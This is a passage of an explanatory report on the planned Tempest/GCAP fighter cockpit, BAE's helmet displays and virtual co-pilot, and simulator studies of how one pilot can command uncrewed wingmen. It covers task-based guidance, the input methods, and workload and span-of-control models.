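To put a box around a distant aircraft, the computer needs that aircraft's position and the directions in which the fighter and the pilot's head are pointing. It uses these to calculate where the box should go on the visor. BAE's current helmet, Striker II, tracks the pilot's head with optical sensors in the cockpit, according to Shephard Media's *BAE Systems Striker II helmet up-close (sponsored video)*.

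All this takes time, and the head keeps moving. If the pilot turns at 100 degrees a second and the image arrives 50 milliseconds late, the box is five degrees out of place, or about 440 metres at a distance of five kilometres. The box catches up when the head stops, so the delay does most harm while the pilot is searching. Software can reduce it by predicting the head's movement, but the box may then overshoot when the pilot stops suddenly.

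A constant error is smaller but doesn't go away. If the helmet slips and shifts the symbols by half a degree, the box is about 44 metres off at the same distance. That is enough to mark the wrong aircraft in a close formation, though the same error would hardly matter for a virtual fuel gauge.

A transparent visor display can only add light to the view behind it, so its brightness has to cover a very wide range. If a sunlit cloud has a brightness of 10,000 units through the visor and a symbol must be 20 percent brighter to be readable, the display has to add 2,000 units. At night the same symbol would dazzle the pilot. The display also can't draw black, which is probably a good reason to paint the empty cockpit black.

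The helmet must do all this without becoming too heavy. At 9 g, a 2-kilogram helmet feels like 18 kilograms, and the head itself feels like about 45. Weight at the front, where the optics are, is particularly hard on the neck because it pulls the head forward.

### What happened with the F-35 helmet

The F-35 program has already tested part of this idea, at great expense, by relying on a helmet display instead of a fixed head-up display. During development, the helmet's symbols shook and lagged, and its night-vision picture was poor. In 2011 Lockheed Martin hired BAE to develop an alternative helmet. The Pentagon dropped the alternative in 2013, after engineers had improved the original.

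Other faults appeared later. On dark nights the display leaked a green glow that made an aircraft carrier's lights harder to see. In 2015 the US services barred pilots weighing less than 136 pounds (62 kilograms) from the F-35 because tests showed that ejecting could injure their necks. The US Air Force lifted its ban in 2017, after engineers made the helmet lighter and modified the seat.

Engineers fixed or reduced most of these problems, so a wearable cockpit may still be possible. But the F-35's record suggests that Tempest's helmet could take years longer than planned. A delay would have greater consequences for Tempest because F-35 pilots also have a large touchscreen.

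It is unclear how many physical displays Tempest's cockpit would have. The RAF's *The tech* sets the goal of a cockpit "without a single physical dial or screen". BAE wrote in 2017 of "limited or no hardwired controls or displays", and in 2018 it expected a large touchscreen to come first. If the helmet failed in cloud, a pilot with no screen would have no horizon, speed or height to fly by. Even a small screen with its own power supply and sensors would solve that problem, and it seems unwise to give it up for an empty cockpit.

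Tempest's software may be another fallback. The designers want the aircraft to be able to fly without a crew, so it could presumably bring a pilot home if the helmet failed. But the pilot also needs the displays to command uncrewed wingmen, so the failure could leave the whole group without a commander.

### The virtual co-pilot

BAE has also proposed an assistant, which The Engineer called a "virtual co-pilot". It could take over some of the pilot's work and might appear in the cockpit as an avatar. The avatar would give the pilot something to talk to, but it matters much less than how the pilot and the assistant divide the work.

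The "adaptive autonomy" that Broadbent described to Flaig is essentially the Cognitive Cockpit's adaptive automation. For instance, the assistant might take over the radio and the fuel plan while the pilot deals with a missile. In its descriptions, BAE doesn't specify which tasks the assistant could take over, whether it would ask first or how the pilot would get them back.

The BBC's *A mind-reading combat jet for the future* reported in 2022 that sensors in the helmet would monitor the pilot's brain signals and other medical data. BAE Systems' *The Pilot making the most out of the cockpit* (2023) gives a more modest account of the research. In it, Andrew Batty describes measuring sweat on the skin, heart rate, breathing, eye movements and EEG. His team worked with Yashar Moshfeghi of the University of Strathclyde on software that estimates workload from these signals.

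Batty's team got better results by fitting the software to each person, especially for EEG. Twenty years earlier, DARPA's tests had found similar differences between people. A squadron would therefore probably have to calibrate the assistant for each pilot and check that the calibration still worked months later. BAE gives no figure for how often the software correctly identifies an overloaded pilot.

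TechSpot's *Next-generation RAF fighter jet to feature AI-assisted operation* reports that the AI could take control if the pilot passed out. This is in some ways an easier case because the pilot isn't giving conflicting orders, and the first thing to do is usually to level the aircraft and keep it away from the ground. The F-16's automatic recovery system already does this near the ground, whether or not the pilot is conscious.

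Giving control back to the pilot is harder. A pilot who blacks out under g may wake after ten or fifteen seconds but stay confused for about the same time again, so a hand on the stick is poor evidence that the pilot is ready to fly. In a mission commander's aircraft, the assistant would also have to decide what the wingmen do, and an attack the pilot approved just before passing out may no longer be a good idea.

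### Three hundred hours in a simulator

BAE is building a crewed supersonic demonstrator to reduce the risks of the GCAP fighter, and pilots have been flying it in a simulator at Warton in Lancashire. Janes' *Tempest demonstrator testing gets under way* reported 10 pilots, 125 sorties and 170 hours by June 2023. According to FlightGlobal, 14 test pilots have since brought the total to more than 300 hours. That is the most impressive test figure for Tempest, but it has little to do with the cockpit displays.

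These pilots were flying early versions of the flight-control software, and BAE used the results to design those controls and predict how the aircraft would handle. The results don't show whether a pilot can find a virtual switch or trust a virtual co-pilot.

The demonstrator's first flights may not show the wearable cockpit either. Flight testing is planned to start in early 2028 (Sampson, 2026). UK Defence Journal's *Tempest demonstrator to begin key testing by mid 2028* lists stealth techniques and launching a missile from the internal weapons bay among the planned trials, but not the cockpit.

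It is less clear whether anyone has flown with parts of that cockpit. In October 2020, Rolls-Royce's *Latest UK technology revealed for a ground breaking combat aircraft* (2020) announced that BAE engineers had "begun flight testing" concepts for it. The RAF's undated account describes flight trials as "being planned". These could both be right if the earlier flights tested single components, but neither source identifies the aircraft or gives a result.

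Much of the rest is illustration or advertising. The picture of the virtual cockpit in Flaig's article is an artist's impression. BAE Systems' *Technology transformation* describes, in the present tense, a cockpit that lets pilots "take control using gestures", years before the fighter is due to exist.

BAE's best evidence for the Tempest cockpit is the Striker II helmet, which already exists. It shows information in full colour, has digital night vision and can show the pilot a view through the aircraft's body. BAE first showed it in 2014. Jennings (2023) reported a £40 million contract for test helmets and an RAF plan to put Striker II into its Typhoon fighters in 2027–28. The four Eurofighter nations have also awarded £133 million for development and flight tests, according to the RAF's *European nations invest in BAE Systems' most advanced fighter pilot helmet*.

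Under that plan, Striker II will reach a squadron at least thirteen years after its unveiling, and the Typhoon's cockpit will still have its ordinary displays. If a Tempest helmet took as long, it would have had to be unveiled by 2022 to be ready in 2035.

Outside the Tempest programme, the RAF arranged a demonstration of augmented reality on a Hawk training jet, using a system that shows the pilot virtual enemies in the real sky. Such flights could reveal a lot about delay and alignment during manoeuvres, but they are meant to improve training and don't test a cockpit without instruments.

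### Project Intuity

BAE showed a newer helmet, Project Intuity, at Farnborough in July 2026. It has twice the display area of current helmets, tracks the pilot's head and plays warnings that seem to come from the direction of the threat. BAE Systems' *Project Intuity demonstrator* describes it as "significantly lighter" than existing systems and says it is designed to direct the pilot's attention to uncrewed aircraft. In BAE Systems' *Future of fighter pilot helmet technology to be unveiled* (2026), product director Andrew Macklin-Smith says the aim is to let pilots "command fleets of drones".

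BAE hasn't said that Intuity is the Tempest helmet. Neither its announcement nor its product page mentions GCAP, and the company calls Intuity a modular testbed "rather than a single product". Military Times reported that BAE did not say whether the demonstrator belonged to a particular programme or when the technology might enter service. Jennings (2026), in *BAE Systems showcases future pilot helmet technology for sixth-generation combat aircraft*, names GCAP only as an example of the kind of aircraft Intuity is for. BAE's part in GCAP makes a connection plausible, but there is no public evidence of a contract.

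The published figures are also hard to judge. BAE gives the resolution as "quad high-definition", but sharpness depends on the number of pixels per degree of the pilot's view, and the company hasn't published the field of view. It also says "significantly lighter" without giving a weight.

The wearable cockpit depends on eye tracking to enlarge displays and change what buttons do, yet in 2026 BAE still lists it among the things Intuity could be used to "explore and mature". BAE's helmet business in Rochester built Intuity. The company's aircraft engineers at Warton may have got further with eye tracking, but they haven't published a trial that shows it.

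### "Perhaps the last crewed fighter"

Sir Harv Smyth, the RAF's chief, made his prediction about the GCAP jet in a Telegraph column in November 2026. He qualified it with "perhaps", which some reports left out. Vesti.bg's Bulgarian article *Следващият изтребител на Великобритания може да е последният пилотиран самолет на ВВС* ("Britain's next fighter may be the air force's last piloted aircraft", 2026) uses "may" in its headline but "will" in its text.

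Smyth expects AI to change military aviation as much as the jet engine did, and to take over the most dangerous tasks. According to the Bulgarian account, he pointed out that AI doesn't tire, pass out under g or become mentally exhausted by the end of a ten-hour mission. Tempest's assistant is supposed to help pilots with these same weaknesses. If it could deal with all of them, the case for keeping a pilot on board would be weaker.

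Smyth wrote that people would direct autonomous systems, set their limits and remain responsible for operational decisions. Technology should support human judgement but "not replace accountability", as quoted in LBC's *RAF chief admits next generation of manned planes could be UK's last*. He also wrote that uncrewed fighters would start flying in British airspace in 2027, and that the RAF would combine autonomous systems with its Typhoons and F-35s.

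His forecast depends on technology that the RAF doesn't yet have. AVweb notes that Britain's Strategic Defence Review treats crewed fighters as central to air defence until autonomous systems are capable and reliable enough.

None of the jobs Smyth reserves for people has to be done from inside a fighter. The 2020 announcement of the wearable cockpit mentioned "operators on the ground" as possible users, and a cockpit that exists mainly in a helmet would be much easier to move to the ground than a panel of switches. The strongest reason to keep the commander in the air is that an enemy can jam the radio link to the wingmen and cut off an operator hundreds of kilometres away. A pilot flying near the wingmen has a shorter link to protect and can still see some of the fight if it fails.

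## Giving orders to uncrewed wingmen: the Munich simulator experiments

A pilot who stays near the wingmen still needs a quick way to give them orders. BAE has proposed gaze, gesture and voice for the Tempest cockpit. Axel Schulte's group at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich has tested similar methods with German Air Force pilots commanding simulated wingmen. Its experiments are the best-documented tests of how a fighter pilot commands drones.

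The group calls its method task-based guidance. The pilot gives the wingman a task, and the wingman's autonomy software, which the researchers call an agent, does the flying.

### What an order has to contain

A human wingman told to "look at that bridge" can guess the rest. *Experimental evaluation of tasking and teaming design patterns for human delegation* (Heilemann, Lindner and Schulte, 2021) lists five pieces of information that software needs. The bridge in the table is an invented example.

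| Part of the task | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Where the target is, how large it is and whether it moves | The road bridge, a fixed point |
| Action | What the wingman should do there | Photograph it |
| Time | When to start and how long to take | Arrive between 10:15 and 10:20 |
| Constraints | What equipment the task needs and what must happen first | An infrared camera; another aircraft must first jam the missile site nearby |
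| Tactics | How urgent the task is and how to do it | High priority, by the fastest route |

A pilot in the middle of a fight can't fill in five fields for every order, so the Munich software supplies many of the values and lets the pilot change them. Some of these values came from interviews with fighter pilots.

Marius Dudek, who worked in the group from 2019 to 2025, added a success criterion. An attack could count as complete when the wingman drops its bomb, or only when someone has confirmed that the target is destroyed. If the software reports "complete" when the bomb is dropped, but the pilot takes it to mean confirmed destruction, the pilot may believe that a surviving target has been destroyed.

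In *Meaningful guidance of unmanned aerial vehicles in dynamic environments*, Dudek and Schulte treat specifying a task and assigning it to an aircraft as separate steps. The group's designs differ mainly in who assigns the task.

### Who coordinates the wingmen?

In the simplest design, the pilot gives each wingman its own orders. The pilot tells Orange to jam the missile site and Blue to photograph the bridge, and each aircraft plans its own route. The pilot has to remember that Orange must go first.

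The pilot can instead give the whole team one order, such as "clear the way to the bridge". The agents on board the aircraft then negotiate who does what. The group built this for up to five uncrewed aircraft.

The group also tried agents that act as the pilot's equals and pursue the mission objective without waiting for orders. In one experiment, a pilot flew a mission with four of these agents.

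A central planner is a single program on board the fighter that coordinates the team. It accepts orders for one wingman or for the team, schedules them and shows the schedule on a timeline, where the pilot can move tasks.

The pilot commands a swarm in yet another way. A swarm might consist of ten or more simple aircraft that react to their neighbours, like birds in a flock. Earlier research had found that swarms perform worse when people interfere directly with the rules their members follow, so the pilot gives the swarm's task to a single program, the "avatar", which translates it into settings for those rules. The pilot's display shows the swarm as one more wingman.

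Pilots found the aircraft harder to follow when the aircraft decided more among themselves. Heilemann and colleagues report that the equal agents behaved in complex ways that the pilot could not easily understand. Giving one order to a negotiating team reduced pilots' situation awareness and control, and encouraged complacency, meaning that they relied on the aircraft without checking them.

This is probably partly because an order gives the pilot something to compare the wingman's behaviour with. If Blue has orders to photograph the bridge and turns south, the pilot can see that something has changed. If the order is instead for the team to clear the way, the same turn could mean that Blue is avoiding a missile, swapping jobs with Orange or flying the wrong way, and the pilot can't tell which from the map. The pilot also didn't make the decisions that led to the turn, and so remembers less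 that might explain it.

### A team that explains itself

In *Single-Seat Cockpit-Based Management of Multiple UCAVs Using On-Board Cognitive Agents for Coordination*, Gangl, Lettl and Schulte (2013) tried to keep the autonomous team and make it easier to understand. They compared the pilot and the uncrewed team to a surgeon and an anaesthetist, who share a goal but can't do each other's jobs.

In the simulated mission, the pilot dropped a laser-guided bomb on a target protected by missile sites. The uncrewed aircraft suppressed the sites, photographed the target and pointed a laser at it. The fighter couldn't safely enter the area until the sites were suppressed, and the bomb needed the laser while it fell. A map and a timeline showed the pilot which tasks had to happen in order and which had to happen together. If the pilot didn't respond in time to a warning about a coordination problem,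 the software could take over some of the work.

The aircraft also explained their actions in a synthetic voice when the pilot asked or when the software judged that the pilot needed an explanation.

In early trial runs with air force pilots, every mission succeeded, no uncrewed aircraft was lost, and the pilots rated their workload as manageable. Gangl and colleagues then planned a comparison for April 2013 in which six pilots would each fly four missions with different combinations of the map, the timeline and the spoken explanations. The researchers would measure performance, trust, situation awareness and how often pilots double-checked information from the team.

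Heilemann and colleagues cite the group's 2013 cockpit experiments when they describe the problems of tasking a negotiating team. Their summary shows why the group moved the coordination into a central planner, where the pilot could see and change the plan, but it gives no figures, so we can't tell from it how much the explanations helped.

### Eight pilots and a central planner

Heilemann and colleagues tested the planner with four Eurofighter and four Tornado aircrew, one of them a weapon systems officer. Their experience ranged from 480 to 3,500 flight hours. Universität der Bundeswehr München's *MUM-T testing in the jet simulator "Pilot-in-the-Loop"* (2019) describes what was almost certainly the same campaign, in which two pilots came each week for four weeks. Each week began with about a day and a half of instruction.

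In the first experiment, each pilot flew four missions with three uncrewed wingmen. The missions involved finding, attacking and re-examining targets while missile sites appeared without warning. Pilots had the planner for two of the missions and had to arrange all the tasks by hand in the other two.

With the planner, a pilot could choose how much of an order to specify:

- The pilot could give the task to the team and let the planner choose the aircraft and the time.
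- The pilot could choose the aircraft and let the planner fit the task into its schedule.
- The pilot could choose the aircraft and put the task before or after a particular one.
- The pilot could fix the exact start time.

On average, the planner saved 0.9 seconds per order. The difference was statistically significant, but the analysis treated 417 orders from eight people as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is. The researchers also left out orders that took more than 20 seconds, most of which were planned manually, so the average probably understates the time saved.

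The planner helped most when one task depended on another. Suppose Blue must photograph a building before Orange bombs it, and the pilot gives Blue a four-minute search to do first. The photograph is now four minutes late, so the bombing has to wait. With manual planning, the pilot has to notice this and move both tasks. Most of the very slow orders in manual planning involved dependent tasks like these. The planner moves both tasks automatically.

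Pilots made three errors when planning by hand and two when using the planner. They took an average of about 180 seconds to find and correct an error by hand, and about 20 seconds with the planner. At 450 knots, an aircraft flies about 42 kilometres in 180 seconds. Five errors are too few for a statistical test, but the difference is large, and the obvious cause is that the planner pointed out the conflict.

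Team orders saved more time. When a situation needed several aircraft, giving one team order was on average 9.5 seconds faster than ordering each task separately, and pilots chose team orders in 81 percent of these situations. The planner turned the orders into 105 tasks for individual aircraft, and pilots reassigned only nine of them. In all nine cases, the pilot didn't want to do a task that the planner had assigned to the pilot's own fighter. A scheduling program treats the commander's aircraft like any other aircraft with time available, but the pilot may want to keep that time free to watch the others.

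When assigning a single task, most pilots preferred to choose both the aircraft and the task's place in that aircraft's schedule, though some were happy to choose only the aircraft. Heilemann and colleagues take this as a sign that the pilots were not overloaded, since an overloaded pilot would probably have left the choice to the planner. *Design, Implementation and Evaluation of a Manned-Unmanned Teaming Concept* (Schwerd and Schulte, 2020) similarly reports that pilots chose high automation when time was short and used detailed control to improve the software's plans, and they could not have done both if the automation level had been fixed for the whole flight.

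In the second experiment, the same eight pilots flew full missions of increasing difficulty, with different mixtures of wingmen and swarms, and completed them all. Commanding and monitoring took about as much effort with a swarm as without one, which supports the idea of the avatar. None of the pilots felt overwhelmed, and they rated their trust in the wingmen very high.

Even so, the researchers concluded that giving orders might take too long in the most urgent situations. They tried to solve this problem by letting the software act first, in the trial of hints, simplifications and take-overs described in the Cognitive Cockpit section.

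### Menus, gestures, voice and gaze

Dudek (2025), in *Assistierte auftragsbasierte Führung von unbemannten Luftfahrzeugen aus dem Kampfflugzeugcockpit* ("Assisted task-based guidance of uncrewed aircraft from the fighter cockpit"), describes a design in which only the pilot starts an order. The software helps to complete it, assigns it and checks it for mistakes. In earlier studies, pilots had sometimes found an assistant's uninvited proposals superfluous or contrary to what they wanted.

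The cockpit has a 24-inch touchscreen with a tactical map, two smaller screens, an eye tracker, and a stick and throttle identical to the Eurofighter's. Dudek built four ways to give an order.

| Method | What the pilot does | What the pilot must specify | Can the pilot review the plan first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touch menus | Taps a target on the map and chooses from menus | Target and type of task; everything else is optional | Yes |
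| Touch gestures | Taps or swipes on the map | Usually just the target; the pilot can also choose the aircraft | No |
| Voice | Holds a button on the throttle and says a fixed phrase | Target and type of task; the pilot can also choose the aircraft and the order of tasks | Yes |
| Gaze with buttons | Looks at a target while holding a button on the stick, then releases it | Target; the pilot can also choose the aircraft | Yes |

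Only the menus give the pilot access to every detail, such as the direction of an attack or the number of weapons. They also show the available choices, so the pilot doesn't have to memorise them. But the pilot has to tap several times and look down a good deal.

Gestures are designed to be the fastest way to give orders, because the wingman starts work without waiting for a review. One gesture draws a combat air patrol, on which the wingman will attack approaching enemy aircraft. Skipping the review is a sensible way to save seconds in a simulator, but in a real aircraft a careless swipe could lead to an attack the pilot didn't intend.

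Voice lets the pilot keep both hands on the controls. Dudek adapted a speech-recognition program to a small vocabulary and a strict word order, using more than 3,550 recordings from 12 speakers. On recordings from three new speakers, it got at least one word wrong in 2 percent of sentences without background noise and 5 percent with it. If a pilot gave 40 orders in noise, the program would get about two wrong. The system can reject some of these as invalid phrases, but mistaking "bravo two" for "bravo ten" could produce a valid order for the wrong target, so the review is worth keeping.

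Gaze selection relies on people usually looking at a target before they touch it. The eye tracker can locate the pilot's gaze on the main screen to within about a centimetre, so it could pick the wrong symbol when two are closer together than that. A marker shows which symbol it has picked. The pilot then presses a button to confirm the selection, so a glance alone doesn't count.

Dudek tested the system in four simulator studies with German Air Force fighter pilots. Two covered the whole system, one compared the input methods, and one examined the software's criticism of pilots' orders. How well each input method worked depended heavily on the situation, and Dudek concluded that pilots should have several to choose from.

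With a choice of methods, pilots have to learn all of them and remember which one skips the review, but the choice still seems worth having. A pilot who is talking on the radio can use the touchscreen, and one who is flying by hand can speak. Each method has problems in a hard turn. Touchscreens are difficult to use under g-forces and vibration, and eye trackers aren't yet accurate enough in all conditions.

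### From "Blue, investigate" to a finished task

The following example uses functions and phrases from Dudek's system. The pilot wants a closer look at a building marked "bravo two" and has a wingman called Blue.

The pilot holds down the button on the throttle and says, "Blue investigate bravo two". The speech program turns the sound into text, which appears on the head-up display, where the pilot can check it. A second program identifies the aircraft, the type of task and the target in the text.

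The order doesn't include height, sensor settings or what counts as success. The assistant fills these in with standard values or works them out from the situation, then fits the task in among Blue's others. It does all this in a copy of the mission plan, so Blue hasn't changed course yet.

The pilot looks at the new plan and wants Blue to fly higher, away from possible gunfire. The pilot changes the height with a few taps on the touchscreen, then says "Accept".

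Before sending the plan, the software checks it and finds that Blue would now be above a layer of cloud. It warns the pilot and suggests a lower altitude. The pilot can take the suggestion, change the order by hand or insist on the original. Here the pilot takes the suggestion, and the software sends the plan to Blue.

The agent on board Blue turns the task into instructions for the autopilot and the camera. A synthetic voice says, "Blue start investigate on bravo two", and later announces that the aircraft has arrived. An icon beside Blue on the map shows what it is doing. If a local cloud blocks the view after all, a small window prompts the pilot to choose between descending and using another sensor. When Blue has finished, the voice reports the task complete.

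Blue also follows standing instructions that apply to every task. The pilot sets these separately, and they cover cases where there may be no time to ask. For instance, the pilot can choose whether Blue responds to an approaching missile by doing everything possible to survive or by using only defences that don't interrupt its task, such as decoys. The pilot also chooses whether Blue holds position or escorts another aircraft when its task list is empty.

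This resembles the contracts in the Cognitive Cockpit, though here the agreements govern the wingman's behaviour. With them, the pilot gives fewer orders but has to remember what was agreed. For example, a wingman that stops taking photographs to dodge a missile may be doing what the pilot chose an hour earlier.

### Should the software propose or criticise?

Most decision aids propose a solution, which the person accepts or rejects. Dudek's assistant waits for the pilot's solution and criticises it.

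He tried this because several earlier studies had found that, although proposals usually help when the software is right, people can do worse with them than without them when it is wrong. The usual explanation is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or fail to act because it gave none, even when other evidence shows the machine is wrong. A pilot who has already thought of an answer can compare it with the machine's.

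Dudek's last study compared the two forms of help, criticism and proposals. Criticism could make pilots better at detecting the system's errors, but they took longer to give an order with it than with proposals. He recommends choosing between the two for each use.

Using a critic takes extra time because the pilot has to find a solution before the critic can assess it, and then deal with any objection. A proposal can save the pilot the work of finding a solution.

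A proposal is probably better when a missile will arrive in 15 seconds, because a good answer that comes too late is useless. The slower method looks worth the time for an attack on a building in a town, where the pilot may have minutes and the consequences of a mistake are permanent. This also fits the group's earlier finding that pilots were surprisingly tolerant of mistaken take-overs, which suggests that they may not examine a ready-made answer very closely.

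Pilots could come to treat a lack of criticism as approval, but Dudek's software checks only for certain faults within a single task. It can detect that a camera will be out of range, that a height conflicts with the terrain, or that an attack may endanger neutral objects. It doesn't check whether the task makes sense for the mission. If the pilot orders an attack on a radar that threatens nobody, the software will give no warning unless it finds one of the faults it checks for.

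Dudek deliberately limited the checks to questions with fairly clear answers, such as whether a wingman can see through a cloud. Whether an attack serves the mission depends on many more things, and a critic that is often wrong would be hard to test and even harder to tolerate. But mistakes of that kind are bigger, and a commander would most want help catching them.

### Wingmen that did their jobs

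Only eight people took part in the planner trial, and they flew a simulator designed to make the fighter easy to control. The researchers automated much of the radar and system management because they expect future aircraft to have such automation. Pilots used the autopilot more than 70 percent of the time. Heilemann and colleagues write that commanding the wingmen was, in most situations, about as difficult as doing so from a ground control station. The results are therefore good evidence about planning and giving orders, but weaker evidence about doing so while fighting.

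The high trust ratings have a similar limitation. The pilots hardly monitored their wingmen, which the researchers count as a sign of trust, but it could also be complacency, the drawback of the negotiating teams. The wingmen were reliable, so the pilots had little reason to check on them, and failing to do so had no consequences. Heilemann and colleagues recommend adding failures to the planner and the wingmen in future studies. If a wingman sometimes reported finishing a task it hadn't done, the experiment could show whether pilots would notice.

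Schulte's group also designed, built and tested these systems itself. The German defence ministry supported Heilemann's work, and he and three colleagues had applied for a patent on a method of controlling several vehicles. None of this is unusual, and the group has reported problems with its own designs. But the measured benefits of its planner come from one simulator and one air force.

The German aerospace centre DLR in Braunschweig has also designed an interface for managing several drones from a fighter cockpit, described in *Mission Management in Human Autonomy Teams* (Ernst, Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich, 2026). If pilots flew the same missions with the DLR and Munich interfaces, and with wingmen that sometimes failed, researchers could begin to separate the merits of task-based guidance from those of the Munich simulator.

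## How many uncrewed wingmen one pilot can command

The Munich pilots commanded three uncrewed wingmen without feeling overwhelmed, but they never reached a limit, so the experiments don't show how many they could have handled. That limit is the pilot's span of control, meaning the number of uncrewed aircraft one person can command without unacceptable loss of performance. A common way to estimate it is the fan-out formula, which comes from research on ground robots:

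number of vehicles = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a vehicle can work alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person needs to bring its performance back to that level.

A pilot can command at most six wingmen if each can search alone for 60 seconds before it needs a new task, and the pilot takes 12 seconds to assign one. While one wingman searches, the pilot can spend 12 seconds on each of the other five and return to the first just in time.

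With six wingmen, however, the pilot is busy every second. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which people performed much worse once they were busy more than 70 percent of the time. Four wingmen would take up 48 of every 72 seconds, or 67 percent, and a fifth would take the pilot past 70 percent.

Cummings and Mitchell also add waiting time to the formula. A wingman that needs help may have to wait until the pilot notices it or finishes with another wingman, and they count this wait as part of the interaction.

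The formula also leaves out the time the pilot spends flying the fighter. If flying takes half the pilot's attention, 12 seconds of work on a wingman takes 24 seconds to finish. The table shows the effect of each change, using illustrative numbers and rounding down.

| Situation | Calculation | Wingmen |
|---|---|---|
| The pilot only commands, and no wingman waits | 60 ÷ 12 + 1 | 6 |
| Each wingman waits 18 seconds for attention | 60 ÷ (12 + 18) + 1 | 3 |
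| Flying takes half the pilot's attention, and no wingman waits | 60 ÷ 24 + 1 = 3.5 | 3 |
| Flying takes half the pilot's attention, and each wingman waits 18 seconds | 60 ÷ (24 + 18) + 1 = 2.4 | 2 |

Waiting time would probably increase if the pilot were also flying, but even if it doubled to 36 seconds, the last answer would still be two wingmen.

### The drone that nobody noticed

Cummings and Mitchell tested the effect of waiting in an experiment with 12 people, nine of whom had some flying experience. Each supervised four simulated drones attacking air defences in two half-hour sessions. One session had seven events that required a change of plan, and the other had 13.

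The drones flew themselves. The operator worked from a table of times, a graphic timeline, or a timeline with advice on spreading out busy periods, depending on the software version. In a fourth version, the computer armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed this within 30 seconds.

Drones waited an average of 35 seconds because the operator was busy with another drone, and 264 seconds because the operator hadn't noticed that they needed attention. Some circled a target because the operator had forgotten to fire, and others flew into a dangerous area while the operator did nothing.

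Including these waits cut the predicted number of drones by 36 percent even with automatic firing, and by up to 67 percent in other cases. Users of the version that gave advice unexpectedly became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they overlooked drones needing immediate help.

Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough. The simulation also ran several times faster than real time, so its timings don't carry over to a real mission. But the main cause of delay still matters for cockpit design, because making orders quicker to give doesn't help a pilot who hasn't noticed that one is needed. In *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, Perkins (2025) also considers the existing fan-out models too optimistic, partly because they allow only for a person dealing with one robot at a time.

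### Three drones against four enemies

The US Air Force's Autonomy for Air Combat Missions study gave pilots a job closer to a mission commander's. Nine experienced former military pilots each flew a simulated fighter from a virtual cockpit and commanded three drones against four enemy aircraft. After training, each pilot fought four engagements.

A friendly bomber was due in ten minutes, and any enemy still flying by then could attack it. An engagement ended when the pilot died, all the drones or all the enemies were destroyed, or time ran out. The pilots could give detailed orders such as "turn left" or general ones such as "attack target".

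In *Reshaping Airpower* (2020), Andrews, Rusnock and colleagues used video of these fights to build a computer model of the pilot's work. They measured how long each action took and how often it succeeded, then scored each task for its demands on sight, hearing, thinking and movement. When tasks overlap, the model adds their scores. A total of 60 or more means the pilot probably has more work than one person can do well.

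They ran the model 1,000 times with the drones and 1,000 times without them.

| Result from the model | Fighter with three drones | Fighter alone |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of enemies surviving, out of four | 1.58 | 3.78 |
| Fights in which all four enemies died | 18.4% | 0% |
| Average workload | 42.3 | 33.8 |
| Highest workload in a typical run | 61 | 47 |

Andrews and colleagues conclude that the extra fighting power is probably worth the extra work. That seems reasonable, but the comparison favours the drones because it sets four aircraft, and then only one, against four enemies. It therefore shows that four aircraft fight better than one. Comparing the drones with three human wingmen would show what is lost when machines replace people.

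The workload peaks are more useful. With drones, total workload passed 60 twice, both times when a radio message arrived while the pilot was already busy. In the model, listening to a message scores 6.6, the same as giving a drone a general order. A steering order scores 7.3, only slightly more, so general orders probably save effort mainly because the pilot needs to give fewer of them.

Real fights would probably be harder than the modelled ones, which leave out hard manoeuvres, routine instrument checks, the flight to the battle and unexpected events. In the model, every pilot also sends the drones ahead before joining the fight, which spreads out the work. The workload figures are calculated from the tasks, and the paper gives no ratings from the nine pilots to compare them with.

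*Human Performance Modeling* (Andrews, 2020), a master's thesis based on the same data, predicts that a pilot could command up to three drones against four enemies with an acceptable workload, using a mixture of detailed and general orders. The original study used three drones, so neither the thesis's prediction nor the nine pilots' fights show whether three is the limit.

### Where the threshold of 60 comes from

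One source for the threshold is *Architecture Based Workload Analysis of UAS Multi-Aircraft Control* (McGrogan and Schneider, 2011). It modelled a pilot flying several Predators from the ground, which is a different job from commanding wingmen from a fighter. Predators were the slow, propeller-driven drones that the Air Force was then using over Iraq and Afghanistan. It was short of Predator pilots and wanted each to fly more than one aircraft. McGrogan and Schneider set the threshold using feedback from serving drone pilots.

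In the model, one or two Predators were easy to manage on a quiet mission, and the workload stayed below 25 for 91 percent of the time. With three or more, tasks increasingly overlapped. With four on a quiet mission, the pilot was over the threshold 21 percent of the time. When an event demanded quick action, the workload regularly exceeded 100, largely because of overlapping tasks and communications.

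These results show that workload can rise much faster than the number of aircraft, which an uneventful trial with one or two aircraft wouldn't reveal. They don't mean that four wingmen are too many, because Predators needed far more attention from their pilots than a modern wingman should.

McGrogan and Schneider were also concerned with long periods above 60, so a fighter pilot might cope with a brief peak of 61. But the peaks in the air-combat model came during attacks, when it is most dangerous for a pilot to miss something.

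### People who don't have to fly

Researchers at NASA's Langley centre have studied how many drones or air taxis one person on the ground could supervise. Aerospace America reports that they flew five drones at once, with each supervisor monitoring only one, and then simulated one person monitoring several. Operators who saw static pictures of a display with ten vehicles worried about the amount of information. The researchers believe that going from four vehicles to ten would "fundamentally change the task" and require a new display.

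Virginia Stouffer, a consultant who heard the presentation, took this to mean that more than four would be a problem. Her conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports, since nobody had to manage ten moving aircraft. Michael Politowicz, one of the NASA researchers, said the number depends on what the operator has to do.

In *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025), Barr, Levy and three colleagues at Bar-Ilan University in Israel gave people six simulated drones to search a town for missing persons. The drones searched by themselves, but the operator had to confirm each possible sighting and deal with faults. An AI adviser predicted the long-term effect of possible actions and listed up to three that the operator might take.

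People found 20 percent more targets and searched 26 percent more of the area with the adviser than without it. Their workload ratings hardly changed, at 57.5 out of 100 with the adviser and 58.9 without it. They thought they could manage 7.5 drones with its help and 6.8 without. Both figures are guesses, because nobody in the experiment commanded more than six.

In an early version, the adviser's suggestions appeared in a separate tab from the drones' alerts. People felt they had to answer the alerts and often missed the suggestions. A pilot busy with messages from the wingmen could similarly miss a cockpit assistant's best advice.

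### A hundred robots and one commander

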